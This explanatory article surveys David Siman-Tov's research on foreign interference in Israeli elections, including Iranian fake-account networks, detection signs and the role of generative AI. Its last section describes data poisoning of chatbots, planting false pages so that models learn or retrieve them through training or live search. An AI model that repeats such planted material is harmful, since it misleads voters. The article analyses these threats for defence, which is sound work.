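# David Siman-Tov on AI, influence operations and foreign interference in elections

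## Who David Siman-Tov is and how he defines the threat to elections

David Siman-Tov is an Israeli researcher who studies how hostile states use social media to interfere in the politics of democracies, especially during elections. He is a senior researcher at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a policy research institute in Tel Aviv. According to his INSS profile, he served in Israeli military intelligence for twenty-five years and is a lieutenant colonel in the reserves. He is also deputy head of the Institute for the Research of the Methodology of Intelligence, where practitioners and academics work on the theory of intelligence, and co-edits a journal on the subject.

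Siman-Tov began publishing on election interference in 2017, after Russia's operation against the 2016 U.S. presidential election. He has written most of this work with co-authors, and most of it concerns Israel, where he regards Iran as the chief adversary. He wrote little about artificial intelligence until about 2024, but it has been a major subject of his work since then. In the early texts, the threat comes from people who pose as someone else online and from hackers who steal and publish documents.

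### Influence, interference, FIMI and DIMI

Officials and scholars often use "foreign influence" and "foreign interference" interchangeably, and for years Siman-Tov did too. He now follows a distinction that Ofer Fridman, a senior lecturer at King's College London, drew in INSS's *Defining Foreign Influence and Interference* (2024). Fridman notes that states always try to sway one another, whether through trade, diplomacy, broadcasting or war. He defines foreign influence as any use of national power by one international actor to move another towards a political goal, and says it becomes foreign interference when the target perceives it as contrary to its own values, norms or laws.

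Fridman judges a foreign state's act by how the target receives it. The target may welcome the act, already prohibit it by law, or be divided over it when it is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly illegal. Most of the policy debate concerns acts of this last kind. Fridman also considered two more obvious tests, but rejected intent because the target rarely knows what the other side really wants, and secrecy because a target may object to something a foreign state does openly.

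Siman-Tov and Fridman applied the distinction to Israel in INSS's *A Conceptual Failure* (2026). They treat an international organisation's grants to help disadvantaged Israelis in the digital sphere as foreign influence that is no cause for concern, and Iran's activity in Israeli public debate as interference. In a 2019 book chapter, Siman-Tov had instead suggested that intervention in public debate might count as illegitimate when it is covert. A clash with national values is harder to establish than covertness. An investigator can hope to show with evidence that an account is disguised, but identifying a clash depends on who gets to state the national values, which is itself in dispute in a polarised country. Fridman accepts that the judgement is subjective, and points out that Russia can regard Western soft power as hostile, just as Western governments regard Russian activity.

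Foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI, is a narrower term. The European Union's diplomatic service proposed it in 2021 for intentional, coordinated and mostly legal manipulative behaviour that threatens a society's values, procedures or political processes. States, non-state groups and their proxies can all engage in it. Fridman objected that the term cannot serve as a general theory of interference because it covers only information, while real campaigns also use money, diplomacy and trade. He and Siman-Tov still use it for the digital part of the problem, and INSS has made it the name of a research field.

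Siman-Tov calls manipulation by actors inside the country domestic information manipulation, or DIMI. Its methods may be identical to those of foreign interference, but it differs in who is behind it. In INSS's *Foreign Interference and Iranian Influence on Social Networks in Israel* (2024), Inbal Orpaz and Siman-Tov therefore kept two lists of warning signs, one that an account is fake and another that a fake account is foreign. They conceded that the people behind a coordinated fake campaign may be local. Following Meta, the owner of Facebook, they defined an influence operation as a coordinated effort to manipulate or disrupt public debate for a strategic goal.

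### The threat as he saw it from 2017 to 2019

Siman-Tov's first long treatment of the subject was *Cyber Threats to Democratic Processes* (Siman-Tov, Siboni and Arelle, 2017). It came out in December 2017, but Knesset researchers, who brief Israel's parliament, had cited it as forthcoming that June. The paper treats an election as a long process with several points of entry, divided into four stages: the parties' internal contests, the campaign, the official preparations, and the vote and count. Across these stages, an attacker can target the infrastructure, collect information on candidates and parties, or try to sway public opinion.

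Israelis vote on paper and polling staff count the ballots by hand, so hackers have fewer targets on election day than in countries with voting machines. The voter register is more exposed, because every party that runs receives a copy. But Siman-Tov and his two co-authors mainly argued that a state could secure all of this and still lose control of the debate. Attackers once wanted to disable computer systems, but in the newer kind of operation they want the systems to keep running so that they can flood them with manipulative messages. Siman-Tov and his colleagues called this "strategic cyber political subversion" when a foreign power is behind it. They distinguished it from work done for local political rivals by hired hackers such as Andrés Sepúlveda, who claimed to have spent a decade trying to rig Latin American elections.

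They also gave a reason for treating foreigners differently, suggesting that a democracy can perhaps live with lies, rumours and manipulation in its own political fights but cannot accept them from an outside power that wants to destabilise it. This argument depends on being able to tell domestic manipulation from foreign, and they did not explain how to do that.

Some of the evidence in this paper is thin. The paper argued that a few hundred users, real or fake, can be enough to make a message go viral and draw in the traditional media, but it offered no measurement to support the figure. For the Dutch referendum of April 2016 on the European Union's agreement with Ukraine, it relied on a Washington Post article about a poll in which most of the reasons opponents gave were false and had apparently come from Russian propaganda. That finding is worrying, but voters who repeat a false claim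 may have made up their minds on other grounds.

Early in 2019 Nadav Argaman, then head of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, warned that a foreign state might interfere in the Knesset election due that April. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu declared that Israel was ready to thwart any cyber interference. In response, Siman-Tov and Itai Brun, a retired brigadier general and deputy director of INSS, argued in INSS's *Foreign Influence on Political Discourse* (2019) that cyber defences protect voter lists and the reporting of results but do little against messages that a foreign state plants in political debate.

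Brun and Siman-Tov named two aims that such a state might have. It may want a particular result, such as the victory of one candidate in a party primary or of one bloc in the Knesset. Or it may use the election to deepen polarisation and damage faith in the democratic process, including the vote count. Election campaigns suit both aims because political divisions are at their sharpest, the public is paying attention, and demand for news makes the media more likely to pass on things they have not checked. An operation meant to divide can succeed without changing a single seat, so the lack of a visible effect on the result is poor evidence that no operation took place.

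Later that year Siman-Tov looked beyond elections in his own chapter of *The Cognitive Campaign* (2019), a volume he edited with Yossi Kuperwasser. The chapter came out of an INSS working group he had led in 2018, with members from government ministries, the army and the intelligence community. He used the term "cognitive subversion" for covert information operations against a sovereign state that aim to widen its rifts, weaken trust in its institutions and raise tensions with other countries. He listed four targets: elections, public confidence in democratic institutions, public opinion on strategic questions, and the economy, which an attacker might damage by combining rumours with cyberattacks. For strategic questions he cited fake Iranian news sites that tried to change how Israelis see Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, but he gave no example for the economy. He also wrote that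 the periods between elections are generally easier to influence, which is in slight tension with his and Brun's account of elections as the convenient moment.

### Russia's 2016 operation

This view of the threat is modeled on the American case, which Brun and Siman-Tov read mainly as an attempt to divide the country. In their view, Russia wanted Donald Trump to win, but it also wanted to exploit existing rifts until Americans lost faith in elections. It had little need for Americans to believe its messages, as long as they came to doubt facts in general and grew too disgusted with politics to vote.

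Siman-Tov described how the Russian interference worked in another chapter of the 2019 volume, written with Vera Michlin-Shapir, a Russia specialist at INSS, and Nufar Shaashua. Working largely from American indictments, they wrote that units of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, broke into Democratic Party computers. Russian intelligence then released stolen material through invented personas such as the Twitter account Guccifer 2.0, which also shared posts by Russian trolls, people who run fake profiles. The Internet Research Agency, a private company with links to the Russian government, ran its own large social media campaign. Russian-funded television networks spread the material further, and American networks also reported it once it had attracted attention.

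Michlin-Shapir, Siman-Tov and Shaashua thought the operators' skill lay in finding an existing weakness. In one of their examples, from Germany, a thirteen-year-old girl from a Russian-speaking family in Berlin told her parents that three immigrants had kidnapped and raped her. The story soon proved untrue, but Russian state television spread the original version and accused the German authorities of a cover-up. Russian speakers demonstrated first, then other groups, and the affair became a central issue in German politics at a time when many Germans were already angry about refugee policy.

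Brun and Siman-Tov called Russia's 2016 operation a "cyber Pearl Harbor", after Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941. The comparison refers to the surprise, not to the scale of the damage. The United States had invested heavily for years in cyber defences that protected its secret systems and critical infrastructure, but Russia targeted voters instead. American intelligence agencies detected the activity and could describe most of the tactics, but they did not understand the operation's purpose. No organisation in the country considered itself responsible for stopping it or had both the legal powers and the technical means to do so.

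The same two authors wrote that the real extent of Russia's influence on the result is unknown and may never become clear. That seems at odds with their statement elsewhere in the paper that Russia "contrived to influence the understanding and behavior of millions of voters". The safer reading is that Russia tried to influence millions of voters, but nobody has shown how many it succeeded in influencing.

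Siman-Tov is more sceptical still in his chapter with Michlin-Shapir and Shaashua. They found no unequivocal proof that information works as a strategic weapon. Its users struggle to measure success, and even an operation that seems to work may not deliver what its sponsor wanted. They argued that even if Russia did play a significant part in electing Trump, the exposure of its role brought so much criticism on him that he could not improve relations with Moscow as he had promised.

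### The quarrel over the 2022 audit

By the summer of 2022 Israel was preparing for another Knesset election, and the State Comptroller, the country's auditor, had examined how well the authorities were protecting it. In INSS's *Cyber Challenges and Foreign Influence in the Upcoming Knesset Elections* (2022), Siman-Tov, Tamir Hayman and Amos Hervitz used the audit to show what they thought was wrong with official thinking. They distinguished three kinds of attack:

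- disrupting the voting process or the information systems that serve it
- hacking to steal information and publish it, so as to affect what people think
- manipulating debate on social media, for instance with false content from disguised accounts

The Comptroller, Matanyahu Engelman, had dealt only with disruption. In his March 2022 report on information and cyber systems, he found "an alarming state of preparedness regarding cyber threats". The Central Elections Committee, which runs Israel's elections, had no document setting out an overall approach. A public committee that should have considered how to prevent interference was inactive. Engelman wanted work on the threat to continue between campaigns, and noted that Israel, unlike the United States, did not classify its elections as critical infrastructure.

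The Elections Committee answered that it had proved in the four most recent campaigns that it could handle cyber defence, and that it had already corrected many of the faults described in the report. Its director general, Orly Adas, added that the Committee was in touch with the Ministry of Defense and internationally known experts. The Committee also voluntarily took close guidance from the National Cyber Directorate, the state's cyber defence agency. Since before the April 2019 election, a special team from the Directorate, the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Justice had assisted it. The four campaigns are some evidence about the state of the voting systems, but not about fake accounts in political debate, which Engelman had not raised and the Committee did not address.

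Siman-Tov and his co-authors took a middle position on protecting the election systems. They thought critical infrastructure status would threaten the Committee's independence, and judged the voluntary arrangement reasonable. This was softer than Siman-Tov's position in 2017, when he stressed the importance of recognising elections as critical infrastructure. They took a much harder line on interference in the public debate, writing that Iran was eager to interfere and that Israeli volunteers had already found suspicious networks posing as both left-wing and right-wing activists.

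Engelman could fairly reply that he had set out to audit computer systems, and Siman-Tov, Hayman and Hervitz accepted that an auditor naturally concentrates on the state's own duties. They objected more to the belief, which they also found in parts of the security establishment, that a country protects its elections by protecting its computers. Yigal Unna, a former head of the Cyber Directorate, had said in a radio interview that February that the Directorate did not need to deal with content and that this was the Shin Bet's job. But the Shin Bet specialises in covert activity and was largely inactive on public social media, where foreign messages mix with ordinary political speech that a democracy should not supervise. This left a gap that hostile states could exploit. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026) has since examined foreign influence on public opinion in a separate report.

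### What the early texts contain on bots and automation

These papers contain very little about bots or AI. The 2017 paper mentions trolls and fake users, but not bots or machine learning. Brun and Siman-Tov mentioned bots once in January 2019, in a phrase about a "vast army of virtual entities". In his own chapter that year, Siman-Tov noted a Californian law on bots while surveying what other governments were doing. The 2022 paper doesn't mention bots or AI.

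The chapter on Russia is the exception. In it, Michlin-Shapir, Siman-Tov and Shaashua defined bots as artificial entities that collect information and act online by imitating human users. They described trolls writing posts and bots boosting them with likes, shares and ready-made replies. They also reported that Russia used algorithms to analyse large amounts of data about particular targets, then sent those people messages that played on their personal weak points. This is the closest the early work comes to machine learning, and it concerns the delivery of messages that people had written. In their preface to the 2019 volume, Kuperwasser and Siman-Tov noted briefly that technology could already produce false images and would in future produce advanced fake videos, which they listed among the topics for further study.

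## How foreign accounts worked in Israeli politics from 2020 to 2022

Siman-Tov's most detailed evidence of foreign interference is in the study he published in November 2024 with Inbal Orpaz, an innovation consultant who had been a visiting researcher at INSS. It covers operations aimed at Hebrew speakers from early 2020 through 2022. Orpaz and Siman-Tov wanted to know how these operations work, how investigators can link suspicious accounts to a foreign power, how the platforms and the government had handled the networks exposed so far, and what harm the networks do.

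Most of their material came from FakeReporter, an Israeli non-governmental group that finds and exposes fake accounts and was INSS's partner in the research. The platforms had already removed much of the content, so the two authors worked mainly from screenshots. They called the result "an analogue study in a digital world". The screenshots showed what a fake profile looked like and how its operator talked to people, but were little use for statistics or for finding patterns across networks. INSS and FakeReporter had already written a policy paper on the subject in 2023. The Intelligence Ministry commissioned it, according to a 2026 report by Israel's State Comptroller.

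### Protesters, an ultra-Orthodox news group and Netanyahu supporters

In 2020 and 2021 Israelis demonstrated against Benjamin Netanyahu outside the prime minister's residence on Balfour Street in Jerusalem. Orpaz and Siman-Tov counted at least five operations whose operators posed as activists in these protests. Facebook removed one such network in October 2020. Some of its accounts claimed to belong to the Black Flags, a real protest movement. Facebook's *October 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) lists 12 Facebook accounts, 2 pages and 307 Instagram accounts in the network. About 1,100 accounts followed at least one of the pages, and about 9,500 people followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators had tried to hide their identities, but Facebook's investigators found links to people associated with EITRC, an IT company in Tehran.

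*Capture the Flag* (Ronzaud, Hubert and Nimmo, 2020), a report from Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, describes how the same operators kept changing the subject. They began in late 2019 with posts in Arabic against Saudi Arabia, then turned on the United States in January 2020, after the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. They criticised Israel's handling of Covid-19 from February and took up the Black Flags in Hebrew from July. Ronzaud and her colleagues thought these changes hurt the operation, because it takes time to build a loyal audience. The operators also disguised their accounts carelessly. They repeatedly used the names Leah and Ori, gave some accounts with Hebrew names photographs of women in hijab, and left the watermark of the Getty picture agency on other photographs.

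Another operator joined activists' WhatsApp groups and privately asked members for photographs of demonstrations. The team that later became FakeReporter began to hear about him in December 2020. He wrote broken Hebrew and used the backwards question mark of Persian script. He also sent screenshots from a phone with a Persian interface and a clock an hour and a half ahead of Israel's, which matches Iran's winter time, used by no other country. Photographs that activists sent him appeared on a website made to look like the Black Flags' own. After Israeli television reported the operation in March 2021, the operators responded with a video on Telegram.

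Iranian operators also posed as people on the religious right. They presented ADUK, a Hebrew word for "devout", as a news service for ultra-Orthodox Jews. They copied most of its posts from real ultra-Orthodox users and mixed Sabbath times and questions of Jewish law with attacks on the police and Arabs. The BBC's *Iran accused of sowing Israel discontent with fake Jewish Facebook group* reported that they created a page for a fictitious bakery and gave the group's administrator, "Ariel Levi", photographs of a Russian Jew who had died four years earlier. ADUK's Telegram channel had 770 followers in March 2022. Many of the group's posts drew few comments, but Levi's Facebook profile had almost 3,000 friends.

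FakeReporter must have exposed ADUK on 3 February 2022, not on 3 February 2021 as Orpaz and Siman-Tov write. The reports they cite date from 2022, and FakeReporter's head, Achiya Schatz, told the BBC that the network arose after the violence between Jewish and Arab Israelis in May 2021. ADUK's busiest month on Telegram was March 2022, the month after its exposure, when its operators published more than 600 posts there. Facebook and Twitter had already closed their accounts.

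A third group of accounts courted supporters of Netanyahu, who was by then in opposition. FakeReporter identified about ten fake Facebook and Twitter accounts after a report in November 2021 that one of them had tried to get an Israeli woman to talk about right-wing demonstrations. Their operators wrote mainly against Naftali Bennett's government. They also designed an invitation to a demonstration, with pictures of their invented people beside those of real activists, and real activists then shared it in groups connected to Likud, Netanyahu's party.

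Israel's Channel 12 broadcast the story that December. The accounts had joined 92 Facebook groups, 50 of them aligned with Likud and nine opposed to Netanyahu, according to The New Arab's *'Iran cyber-op' using fake social media profiles 'coming to destroy Israel'*. Channel 12 calculated that more than a million people could have seen the posts, but this is an upper limit and gives little indication of how many did. The direct contacts are better evidence of what the operators achieved. Orly Lev, a Netanyahu supporter, shared a call for a demonstration against Bennett and grew suspicious only when the account suggested she would be paid for organising it. Nissim Vatouri, a former Likud member of parliament, posted his phone number publicly after one of the accounts asked to contact him.

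### The November 2022 election

Israel voted on 1 November 2022. Orpaz and Siman-Tov outline three operations around the election but do not examine them in depth.

| Operation | Accounts opened | Campaign began | FakeReporter told Twitter | Twitter removed the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split in the Religious Zionism list | 2 August | 14 September | 18 October | 19 October |
| Election boycott, first wave | 17 October | 28 October | 31 October | before or on 1 November |
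| Election boycott, second wave | 22 October | 1 November | 1 November | after FakeReporter's report |
| Claims of election fraud | not given | after the vote | not given | not given |

The Religious Zionism list combined Bezalel Smotrich's party with Otzma Yehudit, Itamar Ben-Gvir's far-right party. Some 40 Twitter accounts used photographs of men who worked for the estate agency RE/MAX, and for six weeks their operators posted only copied jokes and cartoons. The day before parties had to submit their lists, the operators switched to cartoons of Ben-Gvir and a hashtag calling for the two parties to run separately. The parties stayed together. FakeReporter raised the alarm more than a month after the deadline, too late to disrupt the effort to split them.

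In the boycott campaign, the operators quickly opened hundreds of accounts and left them silent for eleven days. Two days before the election, they began posting thousands of coordinated tweets, posing mainly as opponents of Netanyahu who wanted people to stay at home. Several hundred more accounts, opened five days after the first, became active on election day and posted in Arabic as well as Hebrew. The pattern of activity suggested that the same people ran both waves. Staying silent probably helped them, since other users have little reason to report an account that has posted nothing. Orpaz and Siman-Tov write in one place that Twitter removed the first wave before election day and in another that it did so on election day.

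After the vote, about 15 accounts on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Telegram spread claims of election fraud. Their operators rejected the results and called for a protest outside the Prime Minister's Office the next day. More than a thousand fake accounts followed the 15, apparently to make them look credible.

### Fake, foreign or Iranian

Besides their lists of signs that an account is fake and that it is foreign, Orpaz and Siman-Tov kept a third for Iranian accounts:

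- An account may be fake if its profile picture is stolen, made with AI or impossible to trace. Other signs are posts copied from real users, the same reply repeated many times, a username that fits a pattern, membership of many political groups, posting at fixed hours, and links to other suspicious accounts. Operators may also open groups and channels to promote their own material.
- A fake account may be foreign if its operator makes mistakes in Hebrew, types backwards question marks, uses a foreign phone number or sends screenshots from another time zone. The authors also count repeated inflammatory posts on divisive subjects, a well-resourced operation that runs for a long time on several platforms, and a platform's statement that the operators are abroad.
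- A foreign account may be Iranian if a screenshot shows Iran's time zone or a Persian interface, if a linguist recognises mistakes typical of Persian speakers, or if a platform such as Facebook confirms it.

They warned that no single sign is enough to show that an account is fake, and that better AI could remove some of the language clues. Several of the signs that an account is foreign are even weaker. Arabic keyboards also produce the backwards question mark, and about a fifth of Israel's citizens are Arabs. Immigrants make mistakes in Hebrew. Inflammatory posts on divisive subjects are common in any domestic campaign, and a political party can run accounts on several platforms for years. Foreign states also don't always put in much effort, as the careless Black Flags network shows.

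Outsiders usually cannot get the clearest evidence of who runs an account. To protect users' privacy, platforms hide the IP addresses, email addresses, locations and phone numbers that could connect an account to a person or an organisation. Security services can collect intelligence that civilians cannot, while a volunteer group sees only what the operator reveals, deliberately or by mistake. Orpaz and Siman-Tov call this the "glass ceiling" of civil society. In most cases they could not say with certainty that an operation was foreign, except where someone had been in direct contact with an operator.

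The evidence differs greatly from case to case. Facebook used its own data to tie the Black Flags network to the Tehran company, but it published only its conclusion, not the evidence. It also confirmed that Iranians ran ADUK, and told the BBC that the accounts were an attempt to return after it removed a small Iranian operation in March 2021. The WhatsApp operator gave himself away to the people he wrote to. The case against the accounts that courted Netanyahu's supporters is weaker. The New Arab, citing The Times of Israel, noted that Channel 12 had offered no conclusive evidence linking them to Iran.

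In an earlier case, before the April 2019 election, Elad Ratson of Israel's foreign ministry publicised Twitter's suspension of accounts amid allegations of news manipulation. According to JTA's *Twitter says latest closed accounts aimed at Israelis are not foreign*, the company reviewed 61 of the accounts and found no sign of malicious intent or state sponsorship. People outside Twitter could not check whether the official's suspicion or the company's finding was right.

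Investigators can be more confident when several organizations with their own data reach the same conclusion. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, tracked an influence campaign called Emerald Divide that had targeted Israelis since 2021. The campaign overlaps with an operation that Microsoft attributes to a likely Iranian state group, and with activity that the Shin Bet attributes to Iran's security services. Together, these findings are strong evidence of a sustained Iranian effort in those years, but they don't show who ran any particular network in the 2022 election.

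### Did the operators take sides, and did they change anything?

Orpaz and Siman-Tov concluded that the operators did not favour any camp and wanted to deepen the rifts in Israeli society. They based this on the range of subjects and the variety of people the operators pretended to be. The argument holds if one state ran the operations. If several did, or if some operators were domestic, each could have favoured a camp. For example, an Israeli opponent of the right might have wanted to split the Religious Zionism list, and an Israeli on the right might have wanted Netanyahu's opponents not to vote.

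The better-attributed cases support the authors, since Facebook found Iranians behind both the Black Flags network and ADUK. But these cases also fit a simpler pattern, in which the operators attacked whoever was prime minister, first Netanyahu and then Bennett. Either pattern would weaken Israel, and the screenshots don't show which one the operators intended.

Orpaz and Siman-Tov found that most of the operations drew little attention and few responses from Israelis, despite the work that went into them. They compared the difficulty of measuring influence to that of measuring marketing. They also wrote that ADUK had no significant influence on the public, but its follower count is not enough to show that. A small audience makes a large effect unlikely, but some posts reach people who never followed the account. During the Balfour protests in 2020, a senior police officer read out on television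 a call for violence against the police that came from a fake account posing as one of the protest organisations. A single post thus reached a national audience through someone viewers had reason to trust. Orpaz and Siman-Tov do not identify who ran the account.

Their sample may also make foreign operators look less capable than they are, because it contains only networks that somebody caught, and careless operators are easier to catch. Facebook removed the Black Flags network while it was still building an audience, which partly explains its small following. Danny Citrinowicz, an Israeli analyst, wrote in Israel Hayom's *Iran plans to undermine Israel's upcoming elections* that Iran now makes its accounts different from one another so that they are harder to find.

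Researchers can measure effects better when they know who saw the material and what those people thought and did. The State Comptroller of Israel cites 2023 research on Russian accounts in the 2016 American election. At least 32 million American Twitter users had been exposed to the Russian posts, but the research found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Orpaz and Siman-Tov had no comparable data for Israel. The American result is a reason to doubt that the much smaller networks in Israel moved many votes. It is less relevant to the private contacts, through which operators obtained photographs, phone numbers and help with demonstrations without needing to change anyone's mind.

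### Who ran the 2022 election networks

In the 2024 study, Orpaz and Siman-Tov wrote that Iran was behind most of the operations they had examined, but that there was recent evidence of other actors too. They took the election networks as a sign of great interest from "agents outside of Israel", but didn't name a country for any of the networks. The New Israel Fund, which helps to fund FakeReporter, was similarly vague in 2022. Its *Deplatforming Disinformation Accounts on Twitter* reported a belief that overseas organisations ran the 40 accounts aimed at splitting the Religious Zionism list.

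Siman-Tov was much firmer in September 2026. He wrote in The Jerusalem Post that INSS research "showed" Iranian actors running several efforts around the 2022 election, including calls to suppress the Arab vote and a "stolen election" campaign that appeared to come from supporters of the right. If he was referring to the 2024 study, he overstated its findings. He also described the boycott campaign differently. In the study, its operators posed mainly as Netanyahu's opponents and added Arabic in the second wave, whereas in the article they targeted the Arab vote.

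Siman-Tov may have learned more in the meantime, but he cited no new evidence in the article. Citrinowicz also treats Iran's involvement in the 2022 election as established without giving a source. The State Comptroller offers some official support, citing a National Cyber Directorate document from November 2022, the month of the vote. It describes Iranian efforts that year to stir up unrest and division among Israelis by text message and on social networks, including around the election. The document makes Siman-Tov's later statement plausible as a general account of Iran's activity, but it doesn't connect Iran to the boycott accounts or the fraud campaign. The more cautious wording of 2024 is still better supported for those two cases.

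## What generative AI changes in his assessment

In his 2024 study with Orpaz, Siman-Tov treated generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request, as a tool that helps hostile states make fake accounts and posts. By July 2026, writing with Fridman, he also treated AI systems as a target, because people now ask chatbots political questions and a hostile state can try to influence the answers.

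The 2024 study covers operations that ended in 2022, mostly before the release of ChatGPT that November. Its claims about generative AI are therefore mainly forecasts, and its sample cannot show how operators use chatbots.

### Which signs of a fake account survive

In INSS's 2024 study, Orpaz and Siman-Tov expected AI to weaken two of the clues they had relied on, mistakes in Hebrew and stolen photographs. They did not discuss the other clues, but the way their cases came to light suggests how AI would affect those too.

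| Sign | Effect of generative AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in Hebrew | Removes most of them | 2024 study |
| Stolen profile photos | Removes the need to steal them | 2024 study |
| Posts copied from real users | Lets operators write new ones | Inference |
| Many accounts opened on one day | None | Inference |
| Synchronised posting | Little, though software can vary the timing | Inference |
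| Platform data on connections and phone numbers | None | Inference |

The operators in the study made mistakes in Hebrew because they had learned it by ear or used automatic translation. A chatbot would have corrected the Hebrew, and probably the question marks, of the man who asked protesters for photographs on WhatsApp. His screenshots would still have shown a Persian interface and Iranian time.

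Investigators can sometimes find the person in a stolen photograph, as they did with the estate agents whose faces appeared on the accounts aimed at the Religious Zionism list, but a generated face belongs to no real person. Orpaz and Siman-Tov report that in 2022 over two-thirds of the coordinated inauthentic operations on Meta's platforms used profile photos made by a GAN (generative adversarial network), an older kind of AI in which one program makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The figure counts operations, not accounts, so an operation with a few such photos counts as much as one that used nothing else. AI-made faces were therefore common before most people had tried a chatbot. Investigators can still treat such a face as a sign that an account is fake, but it helps them less in finding out who is behind it.

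ADUK's operators copied most of their posts, so anyone who searched for the wording could find the originals. With a language model, they could have written new posts in the same style.

Better writing does not hide how an operator runs the accounts. Perfect Hebrew would not have disguised the fact that the silent accounts behind the 2022 boycott campaign were opened in two batches. An operator can avoid that pattern by opening accounts gradually, but this takes planning more than AI. Orpaz and Siman-Tov had already noticed a move towards smaller operations with fewer accounts, which leave less of a pattern to find.

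Ynet's *The network of fake online profiles targeting Israeli society* describes a network that fits this analysis. Its accounts had long posting histories and used flawless Hebrew, and their operators tried to stir up hatred of ultra-Orthodox Jews, violent protest and refusal to serve in the army. Dozens of bots worked in unison. Ynet called the network "likely Iranian", and the lack of language mistakes is one reason a firmer judgement is difficult.

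Generative AI sets back volunteer investigators more than it does the platforms. Volunteers depend on what they can read and see on the screen, which is what AI improves most. The platforms still have their data on connections and devices, whether a person or AI wrote the post. AI therefore lowers the "glass ceiling" that Orpaz and Siman-Tov described for civil society, and leaves outsiders more dependent on companies that publish little of their evidence. It also weakens one of the study's technical suggestions, to build software that finds mistakes typical of non-native Hebrew speakers.

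### Cheaper content and the "Mothers Cook Together" group

Siman-Tov put the point more strongly in a 2025 interview for Levaton's Times of Israel article *AI tools supercharge foreign influence campaigns targeting Israelis on social media*. "The method of influencing the masses today is through ChatGPT," he said, and he called AI platforms "training wheels" for the people who run influence operations. He said AI helps at every stage, including producing content in bulk, improving its appearance and distributing it.

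Levaton's main example is a Facebook group called "Mothers Cook Together", which took the name of a popular Israeli cooking forum. The newspaper Haaretz had exposed it as part of a network that also ran pages such as "A Blessing a Day" and "Psalms – A Daily Chapter". The operators posted Sabbath greetings and AI-generated pictures of soldiers, farmers, supposed war casualties and invented funerals. They then moved followers into WhatsApp groups that collected personal data. Thousands of Israelis had joined or responded to the pages before Meta removed the groups.

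This kind of audience expects something new every day, and AI let a small team of operators supply it without knowing much about Israeli cooking or prayer. But the AI-made pictures did not hide the foreign phone numbers or the links to earlier operations, some of them apparently in Eastern Europe, that private investigators used to trace the accounts.

The political purpose of the network is less certain. Researchers suggested that China, Russia or Iran was behind it, but nobody had identified the operators. The researchers feared that the groups would turn to politics before the 2026 election, as a nearly identical network of prayer groups had done in Romania. Levaton describes the data collection as fact and the political messages as something that could follow. Groups that collect data this way would also be useful to fraudsters. Siman-Tov said that when the source of a campaign is unknown,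 its goals are unclear too, which makes it harder to counter.

He advised readers to ask whether a picture makes sense before asking whether AI made it. When a friend sent him a doctored image of the Syrian president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, embracing a woman, he saw at once that the scene was implausible. The test works for a picture like that, but it would not have helped identify a fake post containing a recipe, a psalm or a call to boycott an election, because an Israeli could plausibly post any of these.

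The best figures on how much false content is AI-made come from the Israel Internet Association, as Levaton reports them. The association looked at false items about the Israel–Iran war of June 2025 that fact-checkers had examined, and found that AI had generated one in five of the items and 41% of the images. These are high proportions for a technology that was new to most people three years earlier, though about four-fifths of the items were made without it. The true share could be higher or lower, because fact-checkers choose the items they examine and AI-written text is harder to recognise than an AI-made picture. The figures also do not cover who made each item or how many people believed it.

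### Isnad and the work of real people

The Isnad campaign, which Siman-Tov has followed closely, is a useful test of how much an operation depends on AI. Its organisers used fake Israeli profiles to press for an end to the war in Gaza on terms favourable to Hamas. Israel's State Comptroller, citing a 2024 article by Michal Perach and Inbar Yasur, reports that the campaign had between 300 and 1,000 fake profiles on X from December 2023 to August 2024. Participants wrote thousands of messages in that period.

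According to Ynet's *Iran's propaganda machine is already operating inside Israel — in Hebrew*, Isnad's accounts are run by real users from Arab countries, led by Ezzeldeen Devidar, an Egyptian dissident in Turkey. Siman-Tov links the network to the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement outlawed in Egypt. Isnad operated at considerable scale before the latest AI tools existed. It needed willing volunteers, a shared set of messages and enough Hebrew for the volunteers to pass as Israelis, and AI is an obvious help only with the Hebrew.

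They also adapted their messages to particular audiences. Siman-Tov told Levaton that in June 2025 they concentrated on the Israeli left, hoping to strengthen opposition to the war. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, they published more than 2,300 posts and comments on X in ten days and drew over 660,000 impressions, by Ynet's count. That is fewer than 300 impressions per post on average, and one person can account for several. But posts occasionally succeeded. Yoav Eliassi, an influencer known as "The Shadow", shared one by the invented "Nira Levy" with his followers.

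That success depended on Eliassi, who had an audience and found the post worth sharing. A language model can write a thousand more posts for Nira Levy at almost no cost, but it cannot directly give her such an audience. AI probably matters more to an operator who lacks people. Large operations were already possible without AI, so the better reason to worry about it is that a state with a small team could now imitate some of what Isnad does with volunteers.

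### Chatbot answers as a target

Siman-Tov's assessment also extends beyond fake accounts to chatbots. INSS lists a November 2025 article he wrote for The Jerusalem Post, *The fight for legitimacy now runs through algorithms*, whose title could refer to social media feeds as well as chatbots. He and Fridman made the argument about chatbots explicitly in INSS's *A Conceptual Failure* in July 2026. They wrote that Israelis' early discussions of foreign interference focused on social networks. Now AI systems that answer questions stand between people and the sources, and the threat is moving from disinformation campaigns to "the pollution of the information sources themselves". They added that social networks remain a primary arena.

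An operator who pollutes sources does not have to win any followers. The aim is data poisoning, which means planting false or slanted material where AI systems will learn from it or retrieve it. The material can reach a chatbot in two ways:

- **Through training.** Developers collect enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and adjust a model until it is good at predicting what comes next. If a false claim appears on enough of the pages they collect, the model may learn to repeat it. The operator has to wait for a new model, and developers may filter the pages out. But a claim that gets through can be hard to trace, because the model's answer does not point back to a page.
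- **Through live search.** Many chatbots look up a question on the web, read a few of the pages they find and write an answer from them. The operator then needs only one page that the search ranks highly. This can work within hours, which suits an election campaign, and it stops working when the page disappears or drops in the ranking. Users can often see the link, if they check.

Siman-Tov and Fridman give the argument a single paragraph, and do not separate these routes or offer an Israeli case. The distinction matters for their claim about elections because a rumour invented in the last week of a campaign is too late to enter a model's training data, but a search can still find it. Hebrew may be more exposed than English because a planted page competes with fewer others on most subjects, though this is an inference they did not test. In The Jerusalem Post in September 2026, Siman-Tov called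 the answers that AI engines give to election questions in Hebrew and Arabic "a near-total blind spot". If he is right, nobody yet knows whether there is a problem in those languages.

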